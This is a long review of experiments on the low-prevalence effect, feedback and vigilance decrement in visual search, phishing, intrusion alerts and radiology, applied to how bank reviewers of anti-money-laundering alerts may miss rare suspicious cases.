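The two settings differed in more than rarity. In the clinic the radiologists believed they were deciding about real patients and faced the interruptions of ordinary work, while in the laboratory they worked for one session and knew they were being tested. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which would have reduced misses there. That is reasonable about motivation, but it doesn't address distraction or the extra care people may take when observed. The researchers explain that a cleaner design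 was impossible because radiologists would notice at once if half of their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1 percent prevalence would require thousands of normal images.

A rough calculation from the error rates gives a criterion about 0.4 higher in the clinic than in the laboratory, as one would expect if rarity makes people stricter. But it also gives a lower d′ in the clinic, about 1.4 compared with 1.8, so greater strictness may not explain the whole gap. The difference in d′ may not be real, because there were only 50 cancers and the calculation treats 14 people's readings as one person's. If it is real, something besides the criterion differed between the settings, such as attention or the time spent on each image.

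The calculation also shows that the radiologists were far more willing to recall patients than rarity alone would justify. Had they considered a missed cancer and a needless recall equally bad, they would have found fewer than 1 percent of the cancers at that prevalence, according to the formula, but they found 70 percent. At a prevalence of 1 percent, their criterion is right for someone who considers a missed cancer about 80 times as bad as a needless recall. The low-prevalence effect is a partial adjustment, and professionals who take misses seriously can still find most rare targets. These results don't show whether a contractor with a queue of alerts takes a missed launderer as seriously.

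### Hasty key presses

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, objected that misses in the early experiments might be slips in pressing the key. After answering "no" 99 times in a row, a person may press the "no" key again before they can stop themselves. Such a miss would not show how well people search.

Twenty volunteers looked for a tool among 3 to 18 photographs of objects, across 1,400 trials. Half of them could press an extra key to reverse their previous answer. None received feedback, but before each set of trials they all saw a message stating whether targets would be frequent or rare.

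| | Targets on 50% of trials | Targets on 10% | Targets on 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, no correction key | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| False alarms, no correction key | 0.70% | 0.22% | 0.06% |
| Missed, correction key, first answers | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Missed, correction key, after corrections | 4% | 10% | 10% |

Without the extra key, the results closely resembled those of 2005. With it, people caught most of their misses of the rarest targets, and the remaining differences between the three conditions were no longer statistically significant. The timing of the answers supports the explanation. People answered about a quarter of a second faster before a miss than before a successful detection. They slowed down after a miss even though nothing on the screen indicated an error, so apparently they often knew they had made one.

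The top two rows also show a weakness of signal detection measures. In both, d′ is about 3.7 at every prevalence, while the criterion rises from 0.6 to 1.4. Many people had seen the tool and pressed the wrong key, so the rise does not necessarily mean that they demanded more evidence before calling something a tool. A criterion computed from error rates measures a bias towards "no" but cannot distinguish a bias in judgement from one in pressing the keys.

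Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not influence errors when people can correct them, but their data are too limited to establish this. Only ten people had the correction key, and each saw 20 targets at the two lower prevalences. The miss rate still rose from 4 to 10 percent as targets became rarer, and a group of ten is too small to rule out a real effect of that size.

Researchers who replied to the objection accepted it for easy searches. Rich and colleagues agreed in 2008 that something like an automatic key press caused one version of the effect. When they gave people four answer keys, the common answers were spread over three of them, so no single key became a habit. In harder searches, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found in 2009 that people still frequently missed some types of rare targets even when they could correct their answers. A further experiment that made people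 slow down and also let them correct their errors narrowed the gap between 2 and 50 percent prevalence but did not close it.

Eye movements also suggest that slips, in which a finger moves too early, explain only some misses. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) reports in its review of baggage research that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, and a slip cannot explain why someone missed a target they never looked at.

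Fleck and Mitroff doubted that slips explain misses in radiology, because a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while the people in their experiment took less than three seconds. Fleck and Mitroff also suggested that rarity might not matter in radiology at all, citing a 2003 study by Gur and colleagues that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. The mammography experiment six years later counts against that suggestion. The 2003 result may not conflict with that experiment, because the measure Gur's team used reflects discriminability rather than the criterion. When Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, as they would if the criterion had moved.

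Closing an alert usually takes minutes and requires the reviewer to choose an outcome and often to write a reason. A reviewer who has noticed that a restaurant's deposits all fall just under $10,000 is unlikely to type "activity consistent with profile" by reflex. Laboratory misses caused by hasty key presses should therefore disappear in alert review, and the fast experiments overstate the problem by the share of misses that these slips cause. The slips accounted for most of the effect in Fleck and Mitroff's task, a smaller part in the luggage images, and probably almost none in a mammography clinic. They could return if a bank lets reviewers close alerts in bulk or confirm text they did not write with one click.

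Slowing people down does little by itself to prevent the remaining misses. In one of the 2007 experiments, people received "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, and they still missed many targets. Fleck and Mitroff suggested that people may have delayed the start of their search to avoid the penalty, or that the delay was too short to overcome the habit of answering "no". A reviewer can likewise keep an alert open for ten minutes without opening the account history, so a bank that set a minimum review time still would not know whether anyone had looked at it.

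### Combining the experiments

Caruso and colleagues published the largest meta-analysis of this research in July 2026. They gathered 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of 40 to 60 percent and one of 1 to 30 percent. They measured the changes in the criterion and d′ with Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be averaged.

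The average shift in the criterion was g = −1.80 (95 percent confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), where a negative value means that people were stricter when targets were rare. This effect is very large by the usual standards of psychology. If people's criteria follow a bell curve, roughly 96 percent of those searching for rare targets would be stricter than the average person searching for common ones. The average change in d′ was 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37 that includes zero, so rarity had no reliable effect on discriminability.

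Results varied a good deal between experiments. Caruso's team estimated that the criterion shift in a new study would probably fall between −3.5 and −0.1, so the direction is nearly certain but the size could be anything from very large to negligible. They found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, between medical images and simulated baggage, or between tasks with and without time limits. The comparison between novices and professionals is the most useful for banks, because it gives no reason to expect that experience will protect reviewers from this shift.

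The criterion shifted by a further 0.054 for each additional percentage point of difference in prevalence between the two conditions. A drop from 50 percent to 10 percent, the usual figure for alerts, would therefore shift the criterion about 0.4 less than a drop from 50 percent to 2 percent.

This straight-line relation would be a poor guide below 1 percent. It implies that people behave almost identically at a prevalence of 1 percent and at 0.1 percent, because the two are less than one percentage point apart. The Airport Scanner data and the criterion formula, which depends on the odds, both suggest a large difference. Most conditions in the synthesis had a prevalence between 2 and 5 percent, and few were below 1 or above 10 percent. The experiments therefore fit the average bank in the Bank Policy Institute's survey much better than GAO's community bank, where SARs were far rarer, or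 Bank X after its improvements, where analysts upheld far more alerts.

The average shift is probably overestimated. Smaller studies reported larger shifts than bigger ones did, and Egger's test for this pattern was significant (p = 0.013). One possible cause is publication bias, since small studies are more likely to be published if they find large effects. The synthesis included only published, peer-reviewed work, so it could not correct for this. Caruso's team think it more likely that small and large studies used different tasks. They also point out that fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria came with enough data to use. Neither problem is likely to explain away the whole effect, but both are good reasons not to use −1.80 in a model of a bank.

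Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, list the searches in which researchers have found the effect: lines, letters, moving displays, road hazards, luggage, mammograms and skin lesions. These tasks vary widely, but all are visual, and none requires the person to decide whether an explanation for a customer's payments is believable.

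### Without feedback after each decision

The volunteers in the 2005 study learned after every answer whether they were right, which alert reviewers seldom do. The synthesis suggests that this feedback matters a great deal. Criterion shifts were 0.97 larger in experiments that gave feedback after each trial than in experiments that gave none, a gap about half the size of the overall average shift.

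Caruso and colleagues favour an explanation based on what people come to believe. When targets are rare, almost all feedback confirms that there was nothing there, and each confirmation strengthens the habit of saying "no". People who receive no feedback notice only that they keep saying "no", so they may begin to wonder whether they are missing something and become more willing to say "yes".

The evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence for the low-prevalence effect itself. The confidence interval for the 0.97 runs from 0.08 to 1.86, so the true difference could be tiny. Two of the synthesis's 24 such regressions were significant, and about one would be expected by chance alone. It counts in the finding's favour that the researchers had set out to study feedback. But they were comparing experiments by different people with different tasks, and the ones with feedback may have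 differed in other ways.

*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), a conference poster whose author also co-wrote the synthesis, directly compares searches with and without feedback on the same task. In two experiments, people looked for a letter T among Ls, and the T was present on 80 percent of trials in some blocks and 20 percent in others. In the first experiment, 106 people received feedback after each answer, and they missed more targets and gave up sooner when targets were rare. In the second, 98 people received no feedback. Rarity had no reliable effect on their misses or search times, but they made more false alarms when targets were rare.

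The poster's abstract gives no miss rates, and finding a significant effect in one experiment but not in another doesn't establish that the effects differ. A target that appears on one trial in five also isn't very rare. Still, Caruso's team review two studies of more realistic searches that also found a low-prevalence effect only when people received feedback. Song and Wolfe studied the detection of road hazards, and Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe studied novices and experts looking for blast cells, a sign of leukaemia, in images of blood.

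If feedback after each answer produces much of the effect, laboratory experiments that supply it will overstate how strict alert reviewers become. Caruso and colleagues give this warning for applied searches in general. But reviewers may still miss more suspicious alerts when these are rare, even without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave none and saw misses triple as targets became rare, at least before participants corrected their answers. The radiologists in the clinic missed 30 percent of the cancers, although they were not told about their misses.

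These people did have a good idea of how rare targets were. Fleck and Mitroff told participants on the screen, and radiologists know that few screening patients have cancer. Volunteers in experiments with feedback learned it from the feedback. Alert reviewers hear that most alerts are false positives, and the outcomes of their own cases confirm it. If this expectation is what moves the criterion, reviewers would be closer to the radiologists than to Cox's second group. No experiment in this literature has tested this with alerts.

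Banks usually give reviewers some feedback on their accuracy later and in bulk, after a quality check on a sample of the previous month's closures. The nearest laboratory equivalent is a summary after each block of trials. The synthesis found that such summaries had no reliable effect on the criterion shift, but all six estimates came from a single publication. In a simulated mammography task, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota got a strong effect with summaries that exaggerated how many cancers volunteers had missed. The volunteers became too ready to report cancer, the reverse of the usual pattern.

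Feedback inside a bank can also be lopsided. A reviewer who escalates an innocent alert may hear about it within days, when an investigator closes the case, but one who closes a suspicious alert will probably hear nothing. Schwark and colleagues showed in 2012 that one-sided feedback can change how people respond. They falsely told volunteers that some of their correct "no" answers were misses, and the volunteers found more of the rare targets. A reviewer who hears only about needless escalations gets the opposite feedback, and could start to require more evidence before escalating, even without the full feedback that the laboratory volunteers had.

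## Experiments on judging messages, faces and other cases

Alert reviewers can often see the evidence and must decide what it means, such as whether a good month explains the restaurant's six cash deposits. Researchers have studied such decisions using emails, computer-security alerts, pairs of photographs and, in one study, money-laundering case files. There are far fewer of these experiments than experiments on image search, most are small, and their results conflict.

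### Phishing emails

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, had people do simulated clerical work on 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Some emails were attacks, which either tried to trick the reader into giving away private data (phishing) or had a malicious program attached. Attacks made up 1, 5 or 20 percent of each person's emails (3, 15 or 60 messages). At 1 percent, attacks were significantly more likely to succeed. As attacks became rarer, accuracy fell with the logarithm of the attack rate, as it did in the Airport Scanner game.

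*An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, 2019) reports a small experiment with 30 people in three groups. If the groups were equal, the result for the rarest attacks comes from ten people who saw three attacks each, and one careless person could move the miss rate by ten percentage points. However, everyone first had to spot at least 80 percent of the attacks in a training round where half the emails were attacks, so the people who later missed rare attacks had shown that they could recognise attacks when they were common.

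Participants also took the longest to respond when attacks were rarest, whereas in image search, rarity tends to make people give up sooner. Haste is therefore an unlikely cause of the errors with the emails.

Sawyer and Hancock called their result a "prevalence paradox" because a filter that removes most attacks makes the person checking what gets through more likely to miss the remaining ones. The same concern applies to drafts in which an AI agent reports nothing suspicious.

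Later studies of phishing have not clearly confirmed the finding. Wei (2023), in the master's thesis *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to replicate it with real emails, and more of them. Phishing made up 1, 3, 5 or 20 percent of the emails a participant saw, and Wei found no significant differences in misses, criterion or discriminability. This is weak evidence against an effect, because participants in the 1 percent group saw only one phishing email in every hundred. Many researchers make half the emails phishing because of this difficulty. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, a study that did this, notes that realistic rates would require people to assess far more emails.

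*So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021) found that discriminability, the ability to tell phishing from legitimate messages, fell when phishing was rare. The meta-analysis found no reliable change in discriminability in image search. The phishing task was so hard that people performed close to chance in all three experiments, while remaining overconfident, so the result may not carry over to easier decisions.

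### Intrusion alerts

In computer security, an intrusion detection system monitors a network and issues alerts, and an analyst decides which to escalate. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) recruited 52 people, mostly students, to play a junior analyst. The participants reviewed "impossible travel" alerts, in which one user logs in from two places too far apart for the time between logins, such as Seattle and Moscow within two hours.

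Each alert showed the two cities, the time between the logins, how many logins succeeded and failed, the type of internet provider, and the likelihood that the user had a virtual private network, which can make someone appear to be in another country. A reference guide gave typical travel times and a level of concern for each city. As with alerts in a bank, many had an innocent explanation, and the analyst had to judge whether it fitted the details.

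One group saw 25 true and 25 false alerts, and the other saw 7 true and 43 false (86 percent false). Nobody told the participants how reliable the system was or whether their answers were right. The table shows results for the 51 participants whose data Layman and Roden kept. The row on false alerts is a rough calculation from the other averages.

| | Group with 50% false alerts | Group with 86% false alerts |
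|---|---|---|
| True alerts escalated, average | 78% | 69% |
| True alerts escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| False alerts escalated, average | about 28% | about 23% |
| Escalations that were correct, median | 80% | 33% |
| All decisions that were correct, average | 75% | 76% |
| Time per alert, average | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The group with few true alerts had a lower average detection rate but a slightly higher median, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.098). Layman and Roden concluded that the results do not support the idea that more false alerts lead analysts to miss more attacks. They suggested that the effect appears only when attacks are much rarer, as in Sawyer and Hancock's 1 percent group. At the average bank, about 4 percent of alerts lead to a suspicious activity report, which is between that 1 percent and the rate in Layman and Roden's group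 with few true alerts.

The share of escalations that were correct fell from 80 percent in the first group to 33 percent in the second, mostly because a smaller share of the second group's alerts were true. If the second group had escalated 78 percent of true alerts and 28 percent of false ones, as the first did, it would have escalated between five and six true alerts and 12 false ones, and about 31 percent of its escalations would have been correct. Layman and Roden expect a system with fewer false alerts to make analysts considerably more accurate. Such a system would certainly save them work, but these figures are little evidence that it would improve their judgement.

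A rough signal detection calculation puts the second group's criterion about 0.2 higher than the first group's. This matches the direction of the low-prevalence effect but is far smaller than the shift of about 1.4 that would minimise errors if misses and needless escalations were equally bad. One participant in the second group explained that they had escalated many more alerts than the few that definitely seemed to need it, so that no threat would go unnoticed.

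Even that small shift may not be real, because everyone in a group saw the same alerts. The second group's detection rate therefore depends on seven cases, which may have been unusually hard or easy. The reported figures also differ between sources. Roden's thesis gives the second group a false-alert rate of 96 percent and a detection rate near 100 percent, whereas *Cry Wolf* (2020), a paper on the software and the alerts, gives the same seven true and 43 false alerts as the final paper.

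Participants could reopen an alert and change their answer, but only four did, so hasty key presses probably explain few of the misses. As in the email experiment, people worked more slowly when true cases were rare. Layman and Roden suggest that participants saw too few true alerts to learn what one looked like and had to reason through each doubtful case from scratch.

An experiment by Dutt and colleagues in 2012, summarised by Layman and Roden, supports this explanation. One group trained on alerts of which 52 percent were real threats, and another on alerts of which 12 percent were. Both groups then judged a set in which 32 percent were real. The group that had trained on common threats caught more of them and raised fewer false alarms. If the groups had differed only in how readily they called an alert a threat, the group that caught more threats would also have raised more false alarms.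 The people who had seen few threats were therefore apparently worse at recognising them. A new reviewer in a queue with almost no suspicious alerts could have the same problem, however willing they are to escalate.

Layman and Roden also cite experiments in which operators who lacked the information to check alarms tended to follow all of them or ignore all of them, which saved effort. When nearly all alarms are false, ignoring them is the obvious choice. A reviewer might therefore close alerts by default only when the customer's file contains little information, and still judge the others on their merits.

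True cases are far rarer at real security centres than in any of these experiments. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a paper on how security teams narrow their detection rules, cites measurements by Yang and colleagues at a centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01 percent were true attacks, or about two to 13 a day. Another 49 percent correctly matched a rule but had a legitimate business explanation, much like an alert about a restaurant's large cash deposits that turn out to be its takings. The experiments provide little evidence of how well people judge a queue like that.

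### Faces, dots and widening categories

Checking a passport also means judging evidence in plain sight. In laboratory versions, people see two photographs of strangers and decide whether they show the same person. The target is a mismatch, which in real life might mean someone travelling on another person's passport. According to Caruso and colleagues, Papesh and her co-authors found that people missed more mismatches when these were rare, but only if they received feedback on their accuracy. Papesh's team thought the feedback mattered because people could learn from it how rare mismatches were.

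Without feedback, rarity can even have the opposite effect, called prevalence-induced concept change. In 2018 Levari and colleagues showed people dots ranging from purple to blue, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rare, people likewise applied those labels to milder and milder cases. The shift occurred even when the researchers had warned people about it or paid them to resist it.

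Of the three tasks, judging research proposals is the most like reviewing an alert. People read a description and decided whether to object, with no hidden item to find. When bad proposals became rare, they objected to some that they would earlier have accepted, whereas the low-prevalence effect predicts that they would object to too few.

Lyu and colleagues connected the two effects in 2021 by showing that, in the same kind of categorisation task, people widened the category when they received no feedback and became stricter when they did. Wolfe later found the same pattern when people classified skin lesions, though the widening was weak. Whether people receive feedback may therefore explain why rarity makes them say "no" in some experiments and "yes" in others.

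The widening may not occur in every task without feedback. Caruso's team reported that in the searches for road hazards and blast cells, removing feedback eliminated the shift towards "no" but did not reliably produce one towards "yes". One difference is that the dots and faces lay on a continuous scale with no natural boundary, whereas a search usually has a definite target. Alerts seem more like the dots, because a restaurant's cash deposits don't clearly cease to be normal at any particular point. A reviewer's idea of "suspicious" could therefore widen.

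Roden, who had worked as a security analyst, suggested that rarity might also help detection because analysts who see a long run of harmless alerts learn what normal activity looks like, so abnormal activity stands out. This was as much a personal impression as a finding, but it fits the experience of reviewers who have spent months looking at similar accounts, such as those of small restaurants.

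### Default closure or ever milder cases

The two effects predict opposite behaviour from a reviewer who sees few suspicious alerts and gets little feedback. If the low-prevalence effect applies, the reviewer will close the alert on the restaurant with six deposits just under $10,000. If the reviewer's idea of what counts as suspicious widens, the reviewer will escalate that alert, and eventually also the one on the café with two deposits of $6,000 in the week before Christmas.

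In an invented example, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 has a queue of 1,000 alerts, and the suspicious share falls from 20 percent to 2 percent. The results would differ depending on whether the reviewer kept the criterion at 0, raised it to 1, or lowered it to −0.5.

| | 20% suspicious | 2%, same criterion | 2%, stricter | 2%, wider category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious alerts escalated | 168 of 200 | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
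| Innocent alerts escalated | 127 of 800 | 155 of 980 | 22 of 980 | 302 of 980 |
| All escalations | 295 | 172 | 32 | 321 |

With the wider category, the reviewer finds nearly every suspicious alert but sends investigators 16 innocent ones for each suspicious one. Escalations go up even though suspicious alerts have become ten times rarer. With the stricter criterion, the investigators have little to do and the bank misses half of its suspicious alerts. A bank could tell from the number of escalations in its log whether its reviewers had widened the category or become stricter, provided it knew that prevalence had fallen and that the innocent alerts were still of the same kind.

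If feedback alone determined how reviewers judge alerts, they would be more likely to widen the category of suspicious activity than to close alerts by default. If Papesh's explanation is right, knowing that most alerts are false might make them stricter about what they call suspicious, even without feedback. That effect is doubtful, though, because Levari's participants widened the category even after a warning, and hearing once that most alerts are false may affect people less than confirming it several hundred times.

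The effort of escalating alerts is a stronger reason to expect reviewers to close them. In the dot experiment, "blue" and "not blue" each took one key press, but escalating alerts takes extra work, which grows as the reviewer's idea of "suspicious" widens. A reviewer may have growing doubts about mild cases and close them anyway. Written procedures could also keep that idea from widening, by listing warning signs that do not change with the queue.

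Concept change also requires the target to become less common. Levari's participants had seen plenty of blue dots before these became rare. A reviewer whose queue has always contained 1 percent suspicious alerts has no earlier standard to drift away from. The effect would be more likely after a bank introduced an AI agent that removed the clear cases from the queue and left experienced reviewers with milder ones. If those reviewers then widened their idea of what counts as suspicious, it would help the bank, because the remaining suspicious alerts would be those the agent had rated unremarkable.

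### Money-laundering experts and novices

Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *The anti-money laundering risk assessment*, tested 80 bank employees working in anti-money laundering, who had an average of 6.7 years' experience, and 75 postgraduate business students with none. Each participant read 12 short descriptions based on real cases, six of which had ended in a money-laundering conviction. For each case, they answered yes or no to whether it contained suspicious activity that might lead to a conviction, and rated their confidence from 50 to 100 percent.

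One case involved a British company that collected cash from customers and sent it to Pakistan. Over about 20 months it deposited $3.7 million in more than 400 transactions, and it kept records identifying the senders and recipients. The case did not end in a conviction, but about three-quarters of the experts judged it suspicious, compared with a little over half of the novices. The groups differed significantly on only this one of the 12 cases, and one such result could easily be chance.

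Overall, the experts were right 50.1 percent of the time and the novices 51.2 percent. Neither group did noticeably better than chance. The novices' slight advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.75), so it does not show that experience makes people worse.

On average, the experts said "suspicious" 66 percent of the time both for the six cases that ended in conviction and for the six that did not. The novices said it 69 percent of the time for the convictions and 66 percent for the other cases. In signal detection terms, discriminability was about zero and both groups were biased towards answering "suspicious". Ogbeide and colleagues describe this bias as a strong preference for false-positive over false-negative errors.

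Both groups were also overconfident. Their average confidence was about 70 percent, roughly 19 percentage points above their accuracy. The experts were on average only 1.6 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. When they claimed complete certainty, they were right in about 64 percent of cases. If confidence is as weakly related to accuracy in real reviews, a bank would gain little by sending its reviewers' least confident decisions for a second look.

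The experts' low accuracy is weaker evidence of poor judgment than it appears, because convictions are a poor test of whether activity was suspicious. Banks must report suspicions even when they fall short of the proof a court requires. A money-transfer company with large cash deposits might well deserve a report even if no court would convict its owner. Some of the experts' "false positives" may therefore have been sound decisions by the standards of their job, though that would not explain why they cleared a third of the cases that did end in convictions.

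The study cannot show whether rarity makes reviewers miss more, because half of every participant's cases were convictions and nobody had hundreds of alerts to get through. The professionals said yes too often when they had few cases, plenty of time and no extra work for saying yes, which counts against the idea that people in this profession are inclined to dismiss cases whatever the setting. Ogbeide and colleagues suggest that fear of penalties may push some decisions toward yes, which fits Takáts's prediction that heavily fined banks report too much. However, the novices had no employer to protect and were just as biased toward yes, so the cases or the question may have prompted suspicion.

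Ogbeide and colleagues attribute the weak performance partly to the lack of feedback from the authorities, and contrast anti-money-laundering work with weather forecasting, where people soon find out whether they were right. The related doctoral thesis, *An exploratory examination of anti-money laundering risk assessment* (Ogbeide, 2023), includes a poll of 1,497 people involved in such assessments. Respondents most often chose their organisation's policies and procedures as their way of gauging the accuracy of their judgements, although a reviewer can follow procedure correctly and still close an alert on a launderer.

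### Alert review and the laboratory tasks

A direct test would give the same suspicious alerts to two groups of bank reviewers, mixed with many innocent alerts for one group and few for the other. Without such a test, any estimate for banks has to allow for the differences between their work and the experiments. Some of these differences should reduce misses and others should increase them, but nobody has measured their relative size. The effect of requiring written justification is the hardest to judge, because having to give a reason may prompt a reviewer to look again, but it also makes closing the alert more attractive if an escalation needs a longer explanation than a closure.

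| | Laboratory tasks | Alert review | Likely effect on misses in alert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | A few seconds for many image searches; about 12 seconds per email and 15 to 21 per intrusion alert | Usually minutes, sometimes much longer | Fewer from hasty key presses; more from stopping before opening every record |
| Kind of evidence | One object in an image, or a few facts on one screen | Payments and customer records spread over several systems, open to innocent explanations | More, because no single item may look suspicious; fewer if the category widens |
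| Feedback | After every answer in many experiments, none in others | Rare, late and mostly about needless escalations | Fewer than in experiments with full feedback; more if reviewers hear only about needless escalations |
| Written justification | None | Often a short note for a closure and a fuller account for an escalation | Uncertain |
| Stakes | Course credit, a small prize or nothing | Fines for the bank and possible trouble for the reviewer, but few misses come to light | Fewer if reviewers fear a missed case; more if they fear a backlog |
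| Prevalence | Usually 1 to 20 percent in the rare conditions | About 4 percent of alerts lead to a report on average, and far fewer at some banks | More where suspicious alerts are rarer than in the experiments, unless the category widens |

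## Whether performance falls with time on the task

Reviewers may also miss suspicious alerts because of a vigilance decrement, a fall in detection as a monitoring task goes on. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force noticed that radar operators detected less the longer they were on watch, and asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth had observers spend two hours watching a pointer move round a dial in small, regular steps. They had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. According to PsyToolkit, a website that offers a version of the test, these double jumps made up just over half a percent of all movements. Detection fell by about 10 percent within half an hour and then declined more slowly. Klein and Feltmate recount in *The vigilance decrement* (2025) that a half-hour break or a telephone call reduced or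 removed the decline, as did telling observers how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) report in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* that in later experiments the decline often began after about 15 minutes, and sooner in difficult tasks. European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes at the X-ray monitor before they rest or change tasks. The limit apparently came from these laboratory experiments, not from any study of baggage screening.

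The decline depends on how often targets appear and on how fast items of any kind arrive (the event rate). In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one disc was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2 to 36 percent. When targets were rare, people said "yes" less often, whether or not a larger disc was present. They also became more reluctant to say "yes" as the session went on, especially when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from other rows (d′) did not change.

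Performance seems to fall more over time when events come quickly. In one of Jane Mackworth's experiments, d′ fell over time when flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions in 1995 and found that d′ fell by an average of about 0.7 standard deviations from the start to the end of a session. For two of their four kinds of task, the predicted loss was near zero at the slowest event rates and rose to between 0.5 and 1 at the fastest. For the other two, the loss shrank slightly as events came faster.

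### Why detection falls

One explanation for the decline is that continuous watching uses up a limited supply of attention faster than it recovers. Another is that the work is monotonous. People have too little to do, so their minds wander and they miss items. The first explanation predicts the worst decline when items come quickly, and the second when they come slowly.

A third possibility is that people say "yes" less over time because they learn how rare targets are, not because anything wears out. Newcomers to a vigilance task tend to overestimate how many targets there will be, so they say "yes" too often at first, then less often until their answers roughly match the true rate. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this as a major cause of the stricter criterion. It would make many laboratory results irrelevant to experienced staff,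 because a reviewer with two years in the same queue already knows the target rate that a volunteer is still learning during the measured hour.

Researchers still disagree about whether discriminability falls during a task. If people merely become stricter about what they report, false alarms should fall along with detections. But false alarms are often so rare in vigilance tasks that a further drop can't be measured. *Beyond detection rate*, a paper on applying signal detection theory to vigilance, treats this as a major limitation of the field. Suppose someone with a d′ of 4 becomes stricter, and detection drops from 84 to 60 percent. False alarms should drop from about one in 740 harmless items to one in 11,000. An experimenter who shows 200 harmless items in each half of the session will probably count no false alarms in either half, see only the drop in detections, and conclude that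 the person's ability has declined.

Thomson and colleagues tested this argument by making false alarms more common. Participants watched a stream of words for four-legged animals. One group also saw the names of other creatures, which were easier to mistake for targets than household objects were. When the analysis included only targets and these lures, people became stricter over time about what they called a target, but no worse at telling the two apart. Fraulini and colleagues objected to the argument and its methods, and Klein and Feltmate agree that it ignores much of the older evidence.

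More recent analyses also account for lapses, moments when a person is not attending at all. McCarley and Yamani separated lapses from changes in discriminability and criterion by varying how strong the targets were, since someone who isn't looking misses even an obvious target. They found evidence of lower discriminability, a stricter criterion and more lapses. When other researchers applied the method to a large dataset that had seemed to show falling discriminability, they found more lapses instead. Some loss of discriminability probably occurs in fast, demanding tasks, but older averages, including See's, are likely to overstate it.

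### Screeners and radiologists at work

Buser and colleagues followed 41 baggage screeners at an international airport for four months. They randomly assigned screeners to work either the usual 20 minutes at a stretch or up to 60. The airport's software inserted pictures of forbidden items into the X-rays of real bags, so the researchers could count misses. Both groups found about 86 percent of the inserted items.

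Within the long sessions, detection fell only when screeners viewed images at a high rate, as they did for about 15 percent of images. At every rate, screeners grew slightly faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as time passed. An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez also found that the decline in detection depended on pace. Above 5.4 images a minute, detection fell from 94 percent to 92 percent after 20 minutes and 87 percent after 30, so the miss rate roughly doubled.

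These results fit neither of the older accounts well. If monotony were the cause, performance should have fallen most when there was little to do, and exhausted attention doesn't explain why people speed up. Buser's team favours Rubinstein's theory that people protect their resources by deciding faster and saying "yes" less often. The evidence is limited, because screeners could stop when they felt tired and the average long session lasted only 35 minutes. The researchers also couldn't tell which of the searched bags were harmless, so they could not establish whether screeners had become more reluctant to say "yes" or worse at telling harmful bags from harmless ones.

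Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) did a much larger study of English breast screening, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. They analysed the time-stamped decisions of 360 specialists on mammograms from more than a million women, and counted how many women's images a specialist had read since their last 20-minute gap between decisions.

| | Start of session | 100th woman | 200th woman |
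|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled for further tests | 4.66% | 3.69% | 3.24% |
| Average time per woman | 73.7 seconds | 60.6 seconds | 55.1 seconds |

Recalls fell by nearly a third, but the share of women in whom the specialist found a cancer did not change significantly, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues concluded that accuracy improved with time on the task. Two specialists read each woman's images, often in opposite orders, and both showed the same pattern, so differences between the women did not cause it.

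Even with a million women, the English study leaves some doubt about whether readers detect fewer cancers as they go on. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer fell by a factor of 0.998 for every five women read, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 women, that compounds to odds about 8 percent lower, with an interval from 21 percent lower to 3 percent higher. A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists and some 610,000 women found a small, statistically significant loss, with 5 percent fewer cancers detected by the 100th case and 19 percent fewer false alarms. The English estimate for the same point is a loss of about 4 percent, so the two studies agree better than their conclusions suggest. Both are consistent with readers becoming slightly stricter about whom they recall, which spares many healthy women a recall but may mean a few more missed cancers.

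A whole day's work may affect performance differently from a two-hour session. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes an experiment by Krupinski and colleagues in which 40 doctors looked for fractures before and after a day in the clinic. Their accuracy, measured as the area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), fell from 0.885 to 0.852, equivalent to a fall in d′ from about 1.7 to 1.5. According to *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, radiologists who had worked overnight both missed more fractures and reported more that weren't there, which stricter standards for reporting a fracture cannot explain alone. That review also describes a chest-scan test in which a day's reading made trainees less accurate but not their seniors.

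### What carries over to alert review

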